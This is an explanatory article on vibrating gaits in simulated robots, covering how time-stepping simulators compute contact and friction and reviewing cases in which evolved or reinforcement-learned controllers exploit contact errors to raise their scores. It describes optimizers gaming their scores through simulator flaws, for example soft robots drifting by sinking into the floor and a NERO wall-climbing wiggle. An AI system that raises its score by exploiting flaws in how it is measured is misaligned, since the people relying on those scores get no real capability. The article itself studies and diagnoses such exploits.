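# Vibrating gaits that exploit how physics simulators compute contact and friction at each time step

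## How a simulator computes contact and friction one step at a time

A gait is a repeating pattern of movement that carries an animal or robot over the ground, such as a walk or a trot. A vibrating gait uses small, rapid oscillations instead of distinct steps. Some real machines travel this way, and so do some simulated robots. In some simulations, the movement may result more from how the simulator calculates contact with the floor than from anything a real floor would do. Recognizing these cases requires some knowledge of what a physics simulator computes and how often.

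A controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its joints. Engineers can write one by hand, but the controllers discussed here come from an automatic search: an algorithm runs many candidates in simulation, scores each one, and keeps or adjusts those that score well. The score does not measure whether a real robot could repeat a candidate's motion. In evolutionary search, a fitness function computes the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. In reinforcement learning, where the controller is called a policy, the score is the return, which is the sum of the rewards the robot collects over a run, with later rewards usually counting for less.

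An exploit is a behaviour whose score depends on a simulator error: correct the error, and the score drops. Lehman and colleagues describe how evolutionary search can amplify small flaws in simulated physics until high scores come from physically unrealistic motion, and their collection includes soft robots that vibrate across the floor. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, make the broader claim that any optimization method will turn such imperfections into a "virtual" improvement. They call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias. Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected return of a controller with parameters $\theta$, and $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ its estimate from $n$ simulated worlds with randomly drawn masses, friction coefficients and so on. Then

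$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \ge 0.$$

This holds even if the estimate is right on average, because taking the maximum favours controllers whose errors happened to raise their scores. An error in the contact calculation is arguably worse than the case the inequality covers, because every simulated world shares it and averaging over more worlds does not remove it.

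The idea also applies beyond contact and hand-built physics. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the term "simulator exploitation" for the same failure in simulators learned from data.

A behaviour can be absurd without being an exploit under this definition. Lehman and colleagues recount that when Karl Sims scored virtual creatures on their average ground speed, he got tall rigid bodies that simply fell over. Falling is ordinary physics, so the fault was in the score. A vibrating gait can also look odd without being an exploit, because friction and vibration can move real objects too.

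### The two contact laws

Contact forces come from atoms repelling each other at short range and from microscopic bumps that deform and interlock. Nobody simulates these processes at the scale of a robot. As Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, practical models reproduce only the effects of contact, by keeping surfaces from passing through each other and dissipating energy when they slide.

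The law for the normal direction, perpendicular to the surface, goes by the name of the Signorini condition. Bodies may not overlap, the floor may push but never pull, and it may push only where there is contact. Write $d$ for the gap between foot and floor at the start of a time step of length $\Delta t$, $v_n^+$ for the speed at which the foot moves away from the floor at the end of the step, and $\lambda_n$ for the normal contact impulse, which is the normal force multiplied by $\Delta t$. Then

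$$0 \le \lambda_n \;\perp\; \frac{d}{\Delta t} + v_n^+ \ge 0.$$

The symbol $\perp$ here means that the product of the two sides is zero, so the impulse can be positive only if the foot ends the step exactly on the floor.

Along the surface, Coulomb's law limits friction to a fixed multiple of the normal force:

$$\|\lambda_t\| \le \mu \lambda_n,$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the tangential impulse and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. With $\mu = 0.5$, a foot that presses on the floor with 10 N can draw on at most 5 N of friction, in any horizontal direction. Plotted in three dimensions, the allowed forces fill a cone that stands on its tip, the friction cone. A closed contact is then in one of two states. It sticks if the tangential velocity $v_t^+$ is zero, and friction takes whatever value inside the cone keeps it zero. It slides if $v_t^+$ is not zero, and then friction sits at its limit and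 points against the motion:

$$\lambda_t = -\mu \lambda_n \frac{v_t^+}{\|v_t^+\|}.$$

Neither law determines the force from the motion alone. A foot at rest on the floor can have any normal force from zero upwards, and a sticking foot can have any friction force inside the cone. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) describes both laws as infinitely steep graphs. It also points out that whether a contact sticks, slides or takes off depends on its velocity at the end of the step, which is one of the unknowns. The simulator therefore has to solve for forces and velocities together. It also has to do this for all contacts at once, because a push at one foot changes the velocity of the others through the robot's body.

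### One time step, in order

Most robot simulators use time-stepping methods, which advance the whole scene by a fixed interval, often 1 to 5 milliseconds, and resolve all contacts together once per interval.

1. Collision detection takes the positions at the start of the step and produces a list of contacts, each with a pair of bodies, a gap or overlap, and a normal direction.
2. The simulator computes the free velocity $v_f$, the velocity each contact point would have at the end of the step if gravity, joint torques and inertia acted but contacts did not.
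3. The contact solver looks for impulses $\lambda$ that satisfy the contact laws together with $v^+ = v_f + G\lambda$. The matrix $G$, which specialists call the Delassus matrix, gives the change in velocity at every contact point for an impulse at any of them.
4. The simulator updates the velocity with these impulses, and then moves every body with the new velocity: $q^+ = q + \dot{q}^+ \Delta t$, where $q$ is the configuration.

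The order of the last two updates defines the semi-implicit (or symplectic) Euler scheme, which Beker and colleagues say most simulation frameworks use. The *Computation* chapter of the manual for MuJoCo, an engine widely used in robot learning, describes a longer pipeline of 25 stages in the same order. MuJoCo builds the list of contacts at stage 8, computes actuator forces at stage 19, acceleration without contact at stage 20 and contact forces at stage 21, and calculates the new state at stage 25.

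In a worked example using the equations above, a 1 kg block rests on the floor, with $\mu = 0.5$ and a 2 ms step. Gravity alone would give it a downward speed of $9.81 \times 0.002 = 0.0196$ m/s, so the solver returns a normal impulse of 0.0196 N·s to cancel that speed. Friction can then supply up to 0.0098 N·s. A sideways push of 4 N gives the block a free tangential speed of 0.008 m/s, which friction can cancel completely, so the block sticks. A push of 6 N gives it a free tangential speed of 0.012 m/s, and friction removes only 0.0098 m/s of it. The block therefore slides at about 0.0022 m/s and moves about 4.4 micrometres before the next step begins. The simulator takes 500 steps per second, so these small displacements can add up.

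### What stays fixed during a step

Throughout each time step, the simulator uses the list of contacts, the contact normals and the contact Jacobian from the start of the step. The contact Jacobian is the matrix that converts joint velocities into velocities at the contact points. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that this is because re-evaluating the geometry while solving for the new state would require much more computation. The simulator also computes a single impulse for each contact, and therefore a single average force, over the whole step.

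Suppose the same 1 kg block starts a step at rest, 10 micrometres above the floor. A real block would fall freely for about 1.4 ms, touch down at 0.014 m/s, and spend the remaining 0.6 ms in contact. In the simulator, the condition $d/\Delta t + v_n^+ \ge 0$ limits the block's downward speed to 0.005 m/s, so the solver applies an average upward force of about 7.3 N over the full 2 ms and the block reaches the floor exactly as the step ends. Because the simulator does not compute a touchdown time within the step, friction is also available for the full 2 ms, including the first 1.4 ms, when a real block would still be in the air. The difference hardly matters for a slow walk, but it affects a large part of each cycle for a foot that lifts and lands every few milliseconds.

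If the contact is missing from the list at the start of the step, the simulator applies no contact force, and a fast foot can finish the step inside the floor. If the non-penetration condition is enforced exactly, the next step must remove the whole overlap at once. A foot 0.1 mm deep must then leave at 0.05 m/s or more with a 2 ms step, and at 0.1 m/s or more with a 1 ms step, whatever the materials. Beker and colleagues warn that such corrections can be large and cause jitter. The usual remedies they list range from removing only a set fraction of the overlap per step (Open Dynamics Engine and Bullet) to adding a spring-damper term (MuJoCo). An unsoftened correction can be violent. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, an audit of robot benchmarks by Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports a case in which a falsely detected overlap in the PhysX engine accelerated a can from 0.2 to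 22 m/s within one step.

MuJoCo defines its contact model in continuous time and solves for forces and accelerations instead of impulses, but its single-step integrators still apply one computed acceleration across the step. Its fourth-order Runge-Kutta integrator repeats this computation three more times within each step, updating the contact information each time. The Newton engine can use MuJoCo as its solver, and Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* notes that MuJoCo's collision detection, when active, runs at every step.

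The alternative is an event-driven method, which locates the time of each contact change and restarts the integration there. Beker and colleagues say these methods are more accurate but require substantially more computation. Le Lidec and colleagues say that predicting collisions is intractable in scenes as complex as those in robotics, which is why most modern robot simulators do not attempt it.

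### Time step and control period

The time step is usually much shorter than the control period, which is the interval between two actions of the controller. In the robot-arm manipulation benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues audited, the time step is 2 ms (LIBERO and RoboCasa) or 4 ms (RoboTwin), and one action of the policy spans tens of steps. A simulated walking robot also has both a time step and a control period.

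Take a 2 ms time step and a 20 ms control period. The fastest alternation that the controller can command is one action forwards and the next one back, a cycle of 40 ms, or 25 Hz. The physics could alternate every step, a cycle of 4 ms, or 250 Hz. In general the limit is $1/(2T)$, with $T$ the interval in question. (A command that switches abruptly every 20 ms also contains frequencies above 25 Hz, but the pattern as a whole cannot repeat any faster.)

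Step-rate oscillation includes reversals every control period and reversals every time step, but the simulator computes contact in much less detail for the second kind. Reversing every control period gives a 25 Hz oscillation, and the simulator solves for contact ten times in each half cycle. It can therefore resolve a touchdown, a period of sticking and the onset of sliding as separate events, with timing errors of up to one step. Reversing every time step gives a 250 Hz oscillation, with only one contact solution per half cycle. The simulator then reduces whatever a real foot would do in those 2 ms to one average force and one final velocity.

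The time step also varies with the purpose of the engine. Rapier's defaults suit video games and animation, and its documentation page *integration parameters* gives a default step of 1/60 s. A motion that reverses at every step then has a frequency of 30 Hz, which is low enough for an ordinary leg to follow.

The simplest way for a simulated robot to oscillate as fast as the time step allows is for its controller to issue one action per step. MuJoCo's *Simulation* shows a loop that sets the control signal and then advances the physics by one step, and also a callback through which the engine runs the controller inside the step. Either way, the control period equals the time step unless the user holds each action for longer, and nothing in the software stops the command from changing sign at every step, which is 500 times a second with a 2 ms time step.

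The other route runs through the joints. Many controllers output a target position or velocity, and a faster joint controller inside the simulation loop converts that target into a force. In MuJoCo, a position or velocity servo computes its force from the current joint position and velocity, so the force can change at each step while the target stays constant for ten. A stiff enough servo can even alternate by itself. Consider a velocity servo with gain $b$ acting on a mass $m$, with a target of zero and a force computed from the velocity at the start of the step:

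$$v^+ = \left(1 - \frac{b\,\Delta t}{m}\right) v.$$

If $b\,\Delta t/m$ lies between 1 and 2, the velocity changes sign at every step as it decays. At 2 the oscillation never decays, and above 2 it grows. For a 0.1 kg foot and a 2 ms step, the sign changes begin at a gain of 50 N·s/m. This oscillation is a numerical effect of the fixed step, so it can occur without a controller learning it, but whether it does depends on the integrator. MuJoCo's implicit integrators compute the servo's damping from the new velocity, so the update becomes $v^+ = v/(1 + b\,\Delta t/m)$ and the velocity never changes sign. Its Euler integrator treats only passive joint damping this way.

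Contact can also contribute when a foot sinks into the floor in one step and the solver forces it out in the next. The controller then needs to push only slowly, or not at all.

Oscillation at this rate is easy to miss in recordings. Zhou and colleagues found that their artifacts lasted a single physics step, between two camera frames, so a video showed an object flying off but not the cause. A log that records the foot's position once per 20 ms control period also misses a 250 Hz vibration, because the vibration completes exactly five cycles between entries. Every entry is taken at the same phase, so the foot appears to glide.

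### The families of contact solver

All of the above leaves open how step 3, the search for impulses, proceeds. Engines part ways here, mostly because the two contact laws together form a nonconvex problem that is hard to solve reliably. The survey by Le Lidec and colleagues and the tutorial by Beker and colleagues between them distinguish these families:

- Solvers for the linear complementarity problem (LCP) replace the round friction cone by a pyramid, usually with four sides, so that the conditions become linear; Open Dynamics Engine, Bullet, PhysX and DART have used this form.
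- Convex relaxations, as in MuJoCo and Drake, alter the contact law itself to obtain an optimization problem that is easy to solve, and both engines add regularization, a compliance term that makes the solution unique.
- RaiSim's solver starts from a similar relaxation but restores the Signorini condition for sliding contacts.
- Solvers for the full nonlinear complementarity problem keep the round cone and both laws, and accept the harder computation.
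- Penalty and other compliant methods let bodies overlap slightly and compute the force from the overlap and its rate of change, like a spring with a damper.

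## Reported cases from evolution and reinforcement learning

Few published papers describe vibrating gaits in simulation, and many of those are about something else and give the gait only a paragraph or two. None of the cases below includes all the details that a complete report would give: the robot's body, the simulator and its time step, the control rate, the score, the frequency of the oscillation, and the result of a test of the cause.

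### Swimmers, soft robots and wall climbers

The oldest case, which involves no friction, comes from the virtual creatures Karl Sims published in 1994. They were built from jointed blocks, with small neural networks that produced forces at the joints. For swimming, Sims switched gravity off, applied drag to every moving surface, and scored each creature on its speed. Lehman and colleagues recount that his simulator at first used a simple Euler method to calculate motion. This worked well for typical motion, but errors could build up when parts moved fast, and some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts.

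A textbook calculation suggests why fast twitching would pay. The plainest version of the method, explicit Euler, computes the new position from the old velocity and the new velocity from the old position. For a frictionless mass on a spring with angular frequency $\omega$, the energy $E$ then grows at every step:

$$E^+ = (1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2)\,E.$$

With a 10 ms step, a 1 Hz oscillation gains about 0.4% per step and a 5 Hz oscillation about 10%. Drag could easily hide the first gain, but probably not the second. Lehman and colleagues give neither the step, nor the twitching frequency, nor the variant of Euler that Sims used, so this only shows that the error they name has the right form. (The semi-implicit Euler scheme of today's robot simulators does not pump energy into a spring in this way, as long as the step is short enough.)

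Sims eventually used an adaptive Runge-Kutta method, which shortens the step when its error estimate grows. It typically took 1 to 5 steps per 1/30 s of motion. The creatures' neural networks updated twice per physics step, so a joint force could still change sign at every step, but the better integrator presumably kept creatures from benefiting from this.

A bug in Sims's collision code also let creatures shoot into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own parts together in a certain way, which helped them in the jumping trials. This exploited a contact error, but it took only one well-placed knock and no oscillation.

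The clearest vibrating gait in the collection comes from the soft robots that Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) describe in *Unshackling Evolution*. Each robot was a cluster of soft cubes, called voxels, in a grid that usually measured 10 by 10 by 10. Some voxels were passive, and others acted as muscles, swelling and shrinking by 20% in volume at a preset frequency, in one of two opposite phases. A robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved over ten muscle cycles. Each treatment consisted of 35 runs with 30 robots over 1000 generations.

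Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator, VoxCAD, set its time step with a heuristic that assumed bodies with more cells were less stable and gave them shorter steps. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells, which were simulated with a long step. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision and corrected the overlap with an upward force. These corrections made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

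In this account, a cell moving down at speed $v$ can sink by up to $v\,\Delta t$ before the floor reacts. The floor does not slow the cell on the way in, but it pushes over the whole depth on the way out. If it pushes like a spring of stiffness $k$, it adds up to $\frac{1}{2}k(v\,\Delta t)^2$ of energy, so doubling the time step can quadruple the energy gained. The simulator's floor did push like a spring. *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (2012), which describes VoxCAD's contact model, explains that a very stiff floor would have required a very short time step, so the simulator gave the floor the same stiffness as whichever voxel touched it.

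The muscles followed a fixed cycle that no controller could speed up, so any faster vibration must have come from the contact itself. Lehman and colleagues do not give the vibration's frequency or the length of the simulation's time step.

They also do not explain how a vertical push became horizontal travel, which requires friction to act unequally over the cycle. VoxCAD's friction model had a weakness in how it restored static friction. Each voxel on the floor carried a flag for static friction, which the simulator cleared at the first time step in which the sideways force exceeded the threshold, allowing the voxel to slide. The voxel could stick again only once the simulator detected that it had stopped, but a voxel that reversed direction between two steps might never show a velocity close enough to zero. The designers foresaw this problem. *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*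 mentions voxels that wrongly escape static friction when they change direction, and describes a rule that artificially halts slow voxels. It is unknown whether this rule took effect on the drifting robots' voxels.

The fix increased damping during ground contact, raised the minimum body size, and changed the time-step calculation to reduce penetration. The last two changes affect the time step, either directly or through the number of cells, which fits the diagnosis. But more damping would also slow a robot whose bouncing gait was realistic. Lehman and colleagues do not report the effect of each change separately, or what the vibrating robots scored afterwards.

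Robots in this system could vibrate without exploiting the simulator. Cheney and colleagues sorted their evolved robots by how they moved, and one common class was the "Jitter (or Bouncer)", a long body that bounces its rear section up and down to push itself forward. As described, this gait does not require a foot to sink into the floor, since a body whose muscles swell and shrink can also bounce at the muscle frequency on a real floor. Cheney and colleagues also cite earlier work in which researchers had built a robot designed with the same simulator and actuated it in a pressure chamber.

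A third case in the Lehman collection comes from NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train simulated robots by evolution and can put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a "wiggle" that carried them straight up the walls. The developers traced it to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and closed the loophole, after which the robots walked around the walls. Lehman and colleagues do not say what the bug was or how fast the robots wiggled. The bug could have been a friction error, a faulty correction of overlaps, or a rule about steps and slopes that has little to do with contact forces.

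### Crawlers that did not vibrate, and feet that slid first

Taylor and Massey used long time steps but reported no vibrating gaits in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. In 1999 and early 2000 they rebuilt Sims's system with the commercial engine MathEngine. Their step was generally 50 ms, so a motion that reversed at every step would have had a frequency of only 10 Hz. The maximum size of a creature ranged from 4 to 10 round-ended cylinders, and controllers drove the joints by applying torque towards a target angle. The score rewarded movement over 10 to 50 simulated seconds. Taylor and Massey even adjusted the odds so that the first generation contained more sine and sawtooth generators.

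Taylor and Massey mention no vibrating or sliding gait, although their setup seems favorable to vibration. Their crawlers either used the whole body to move or pushed themselves along with appendages. This is weak evidence that such gaits were unlikely to evolve, because they had less time for crawlers than for swimmers and often continued only those runs whose early creatures looked interesting. They also screened for numerical errors. Some creatures moved so violently that the engine could no longer resolve the forces at the given time step, and their parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey therefore counted the engine's warnings, aborted any creature that caused too many, and checked for implausibly high velocities. A creature that exploited contact errors might have failed these checks, or it might have passed them if its errors were small and regular.

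They also report that Thomas Ray, who bred creatures by eye with the same engine, kept such errors on purpose. He selected some creatures whose parts flew apart and then returned to their proper places, because he liked how this looked.

Sliding feet appear in Wiley's *Observations on the Evolution of Neural Networks*. Wiley evolved controllers for a four-legged robot loosely modelled on Sony's robot dog AIBO, with a hip and a knee in each leg. Wiley simulated the robot with Open Dynamics Engine (ODE), through a package called Breve. Each leg had a neural network that set the target velocities of its two joints. Each network received a square wave as a rhythm, and the wave's period could also evolve. Each generation had 30 controllers. Each controller ran for 20 simulated seconds, later 10, and its score was the square of the forward distance it covered.

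In most runs the gait developed through the same stages. At first the body rocked back and forth over motionless feet. As the rocking grew stronger, the front feet began to "jitter forward slightly", and later they pulled the robot along by sliding over the ground, dragging the rear feet behind. Then the rear feet began to slide forward too. Finally, the feet began to leave the ground, producing a proper walk.

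Wiley does not claim that the early shuffle was an exploit, and the networks' weak initial outputs explain it. Wiley started all networks this way to keep the first generation from falling over, so the joints could barely move and the robots could not have stepped. The shuffle's period was probably not close to the time step. Wiley found that the evolved period hardly changed after the first few generations, and that a finished walker stopped working when its period was altered. The ancestors of a slow, ambling walker therefore presumably shuffled at about the same slow rhythm, although Wiley gives neither the periods nor the time step.

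A sliding gait can arise from uneven load alone, as in Wiley's bounding robots. A heavy head pressed the front feet down harder than the rear feet. When the robot pulled its legs together, both pairs slid, but the rear pair slid further, so the robot moved forward.

Wiley's finding that final speed hardly depended on friction, except at very high values, deserves more suspicion than it got. Because the early stages depended so much on sliding, Wiley repeated the evolution on floors with friction coefficients from about 0.0002 to 12.8 (the default was 0.2), with eight trials per value. The result surprised Wiley, who had expected speed to fall at both ends of the range. On slippery floors the robots slid or dragged their feet, and on rough ones they lifted them.

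Coulomb's law caps the distance that any gait can cover, because over a run on level ground the normal force must average out to roughly the robot's weight. Starting from rest, the centre of mass can therefore travel at most about

$$x_{\max} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu\, g\, t^2.$$

For $\mu = 0.2$ and 10 seconds, the limit is 98 m, which is too large to matter. For $\mu = 0.0002$, it is about 10 cm. If the robots on the most slippery floor covered even one metre, the simulated floor gave them about ten times the grip that Coulomb friction allows. This is only a suspicion, because Wiley does not state the unit of distance or the value of gravity, and Breve or ODE may have used the friction setting for something other than a Coulomb coefficient. Such an error would also help every gait, fast or slow. Still, a sweep that appears to show robustness may instead show that the friction setting did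 not do what its name suggests.

### Two robots that learned to take short, rapid steps

The most informative case from reinforcement learning is in *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues, 2021), which describes a method for training simulated robots to move like animals without copying recordings of them. For comparison, the researchers also trained policies without the component meant to make the gaits natural, and those policies produced vibrating gaits that exploit the simulator's contact and friction calculations.

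The experiments used two light robots with strong joints. Bolt is a biped with 6 joints, a mass of 1.3 kg and a hip height of 35 cm. Solo is a quadruped with 8 joints, a mass of 2.2 kg and a hip height of 24 cm. Every joint could produce up to 2.7 N·m and turn at up to $4\pi$ radians per second. In the Bullet simulator, a neural network policy set the joint torques directly 200 times a second, so it could alternate them at up to 100 Hz. Its inputs included whether each foot was touching the ground.

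Training used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards a policy for random actions as well as for success. The policy took 200 actions a second with a discount of 0.995 per action, which gives an effective horizon of about one second. Bolt had to maintain a speed of 1.05 or 2.10 m/s, and Solo 0.60 or 0.96 m/s. The training curves cover five random seeds.

The score paid nothing for extra speed. A run ended as soon as the robot left a permitted range of motion, and until then each step earned

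$$r_P = \left(1 - \frac{\|\tau \dot q\|}{\|\tau_{\max} \dot q_{\max}\|}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\|\tau\|}{\|\tau_{\max}\|}\right),$$

where $\tau$ stands for the joint torques and $\dot q$ for the joint velocities. The first factor favours low power and the second low torque. In the comparison runs the permitted range covered only forward speed and sideways position. In the main runs the centre of mass also had to stay near the path of a spring-loaded inverted pendulum, a standard model of running in which a point mass bounces on a springy, massless leg.

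With only the loose limits, both robots learned to hold the required speed, but no seed produced natural movement. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues report that each seed rapidly converged to an aperiodic gait, one without a repeating cycle, and that both robots took short, rapid steps on nearly straight legs. They say the aperiodic gaits exploit the simulation's omission of effects such as motor dynamics and joint friction, as well as inaccuracies in its contact dynamics, "specifically the transition from static to dynamic friction regimes", meaning the change from sticking to sliding. They attribute the short, rapid steps to the energy reward, because the model has no elastic muscles and such steps minimize the energy and torque needed to hold the body up.

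A simple calculation supports the reward explanation. Suppose Bolt stands on one leg made of two equal segments, each 17.5 cm long (an assumed figure). If the knee is bent so that each segment leans 30 degrees from the vertical, the knee must produce about 1.1 N·m to carry the robot's weight of 12.8 N. At 5 degrees it needs only about 0.2 N·m. If no other joint exerts any torque, this raises the torque factor in the reward from 0.83 to 0.97. Straight legs therefore earn more reward throughout every run, whatever happens at the foot.

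Short steps reduce hip torque for a similar reason. When the foot is 10 cm ahead of the hip and the ground pushes straight up, the hip must produce almost 1.3 N·m. At 2.5 cm it needs a quarter of that. But to hold 1.05 m/s, a robot must take about 5 steps per second if each is 20 cm long, and 21 if each is 5 cm. Swinging the legs faster takes more torque, which at a fixed speed is roughly inversely proportional to step length. The best step length balances these two effects, and it is shorter for lighter legs. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues call the two robots abnormally lightweight and their joints overpowered, so an optimizer could end up with short, rapid steps even in a simulator with perfect contact.

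At 21 steps per second, the policy would still issue nine or ten actions per step. A gait like that looks frantic on video, but it is far slower than the 100 Hz at which the commands could alternate. The authors do not report the step frequency, physics time step, friction coefficient or solver settings, so their result does not establish that the robots oscillated at the control rate, let alone at the physics rate.

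The friction explanation has less evidence. The paper does not measure slip or test different contact settings, and all of its experiments are in simulation. The explanation could still be right. The researchers watched the gaits and knew their simulator, and a policy that senses which feet touch the ground and sets torques every 5 ms is well placed to exploit the boundary between sticking and sliding. But irregular steps alone do not point to friction. The algorithm rewards randomness, and the researchers do not say whether the recorded gaits used sampled actions or the policy's average action. If the actions were sampled, noise alone would vary the torques at every control period.

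The policies in the main runs had the same simulator, control rate, energy reward and training algorithm, but they settled into nearly periodic gaits, a run for Bolt and a trot for Solo. Contact errors, reward and noise therefore do not make a rapid aperiodic gait inevitable. They lead to one only when the permitted range is wide enough. The pendulum path includes flight phases, so it directly rules out a low shuffle, whatever its cause.

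The policies without the pendulum did as well or better in training speed, robustness and energy used per distance travelled, so these measures did not reveal a problem. This could be because the energy reward favours short steps or because friction errors let the robot slide using little energy. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the contact calculation but not the reward, or the reverse.

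### Similar symptoms with other causes

Some recent reports describe similar effects with a different cause. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a large humanoid, HRP-5P, on simulated ground whose shape changes at random. A limitation of the method is that the floor may move under the supporting foot and thrust the robot upward. As with the soft robots, the robot gains energy from a floor that pushes where it should not. But here the training procedure causes the push by moving the ground, and the robot does not have to vibrate to trigger it.

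*Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) describes a two-legged entertainment robot with an "excited motion" in which it rapidly shakes its torso. The policy tended to "cheat by keeping the toes on the ground" when the feet should have lifted. The designers fixed this by increasing the reward for matching the torso's rotation speed, without changing the contact model. This suggests the behavior was not a contact exploit, although shaking on planted toes looks much like a vibrating gait.

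In *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024), which evolved bodies made of active and passive springs, some robots occasionally gained forward momentum by swinging limbs that never touched the ground. Some of Sims's walkers similarly rocked themselves forward by wagging an appendage in the air. This can happen without any simulation error. A swinging limb pushes back on the body, and the feet on the ground pass that push to the floor, where friction can resist it more in one direction than in the other.

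The blog post *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes a simulator exploit that the score did not reveal. A student had evolved soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm, and the graph of the best score looked healthy, rising steadily and then leveling off. The supervisor asked for a video anyway, and it showed a robot using a bug in the physics simulation to fly away. The post does not identify the simulator or the bug.

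### What these reports can establish

| Case | Simulator | Time step | Control | Frequency of the motion | Check on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching swimmers (Lehman and colleagues) | Sims's own, Euler method | not given | neural network; rate not given | not given | Sims patched the exploit |
| Vibrating soft robots (Lehman and colleagues) | VoxCAD | longer for smaller bodies; values not given | fixed muscle cycle | not given | three repairs, no separate results |
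| Wall-climbing robots (Lehman and colleagues) | Torque | not given | not given | not given | developers closed the loophole |
| Sliding quadruped (Wiley) | ODE through Breve | not given | square wave with evolved period | not given | friction sweep, for another purpose |
| Bolt and Solo (Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues) | Bullet | not given | 200 Hz | not given | none on contact |

We can conclude from the table, with some confidence, that search produces gaits of this general kind without anyone asking for them. This has happened with evolution and reinforcement learning, with rigid and soft bodies, and in several unrelated engines. In some set-ups it is the normal outcome. Wiley saw the sliding stage in most runs, and Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues saw unnatural gaits in every seed of their comparison runs.

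These cases do not show how common vibrating gaits are in general. Lehman and colleagues received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, so the share of vibrating gaits among them reflects what people remember and enjoy telling. Other practices keep cases from being reported. Taylor and Massey's checks removed unstable creatures before anyone could look at them, and a researcher who sees a robot shuffle can add a penalty and move on without writing it up.

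The reports give even less evidence about which error is responsible. No row lists an oscillation frequency, so readers cannot tell whether any motion had a period near the time step. They can at best infer the solver from the engine's name, which is not enough to determine the contact settings. The soft robots are the best-supported case because the account describes a specific mechanism and a repair aimed at it, but it does not show that the score depended on the error. Showing that would require running the same evolved robot before and after the repair with nothing else changed, and none of these accounts includes such a test.

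## How oscillation becomes travel, in real machines and in simulation

None of the accounts above distinguishes travel that would be possible on a real floor from travel that is possible only in the simulator. The two are hard to tell apart by eye because shaking moves real objects too. A vibrating phone creeps across a table, and factories move small parts along shaking trays.

A force that pushes forwards and backwards equally hard, for equal times, adds up to zero over a cycle. Friction can still turn it into net travel by resisting the backward half of the cycle more than the forward half. This conversion is called rectification.

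### How friction favours one direction

One way to turn oscillation into travel is to vary the load on the foot. The friction limit is proportional to the normal force, so a foot can stick when it presses down hard during the backward push, then slide when it presses down lightly during the forward push.

The size of the effect is easiest to see with a friction law simpler than Coulomb's. Cicconofri, Becker and colleagues (2017), in *The inversion of motion of bristle bots*, use a friction force proportional to both the load $N$ and the sliding velocity $v$ of the foot, $f = -\mu N v$. Once the motion has settled into a repeating cycle, the average horizontal force must be zero, so the average of $Nv$ must be zero as well. Write each quantity as its average plus a fluctuation, $N = \bar N + N'$ and $v = \bar v + v'$. Then

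$$\bar v = -\frac{\langle N' v' \rangle}{\bar N},$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over a cycle. If the foot slides backwards while its load is above average and forwards while its load is below average, the product is negative and the body drifts forwards. Timing matters as much as strength. For smooth, wave-like oscillations, the drift is fastest when load and sliding velocity vary in exact opposition, and it vanishes when they are a quarter of a cycle apart.

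A body can also travel under a constant load by moving slowly one way and jerking back the other, because Coulomb friction cancels a gentle push completely but a hard push only in part. *Rectification of asymmetric surface vibrations with dry friction* (Baule and Sollich, 2012) exactly solves a model of this kind, in which a surface kicks an object at random with unequal strength in the two directions. As dry friction gets stronger, the object's average velocity can rise before it falls. A simulated controller could use either method, or both.

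### Machines that travel by vibrating

*Analysis and Motion Control of a Centrifugal-Force Microrobotic Platform* (Vartholomeos, Vlachos and Papadopoulos) describes a small robot that turns vibration into travel by varying the load on its feet. A motor spins an off-centre weight. Near the top of its circle, the weight reduces the load on the feet and the body slides forwards. Near the bottom, it presses the feet down, so friction soon stops the backward slide. The robot stays still if the motor turns too slowly for the horizontal force to overcome friction, and tips if the motor turns too fast. Between these limits, the prototype, which has two such motors, reached more than 2 mm/s.

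Many vibrating robots stand on slanted bristles, which add a preferred direction of travel. *Swarming, swirling and stasis in sequestered bristle-bots* (Giomi, Hawley-Weld and Mahadevan, 2013) describes 15.5 g robots made from toothbrush heads and phone vibration motors that turned 150 times a second. The bristles bend as the motor's spinning weight presses down, then recoil as the load comes off, and their tips slip forward over the floor. In experiments, speed rose linearly with bristle length. Short, stiff bristles made the robots rebound and jump.

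For a flexible leg of length $l$ at an angle $\alpha$ to the ground, Notomista, Mayya and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of a Class of Vibration-Driven Robots*, derive the speed

$$v = \frac{\omega}{2\pi}\, l\,\big[\cos(\alpha - \vartheta) - \cos\alpha\big],$$

where $\omega$ is the motor's angular velocity and $\vartheta$ the angle through which the load bends the leg. The expression is simply one slip per turn of the motor, multiplied by turns per second. In experiments at various leg angles and motor speeds, the researchers found that it predicted the robot's speed accurately. They also had the robot follow a path at 3.5 and at 7 cm/s. It followed the slower one well and the faster one less well, which they put down to the robot beginning to rock on its legs as a rigid body instead of bending them.

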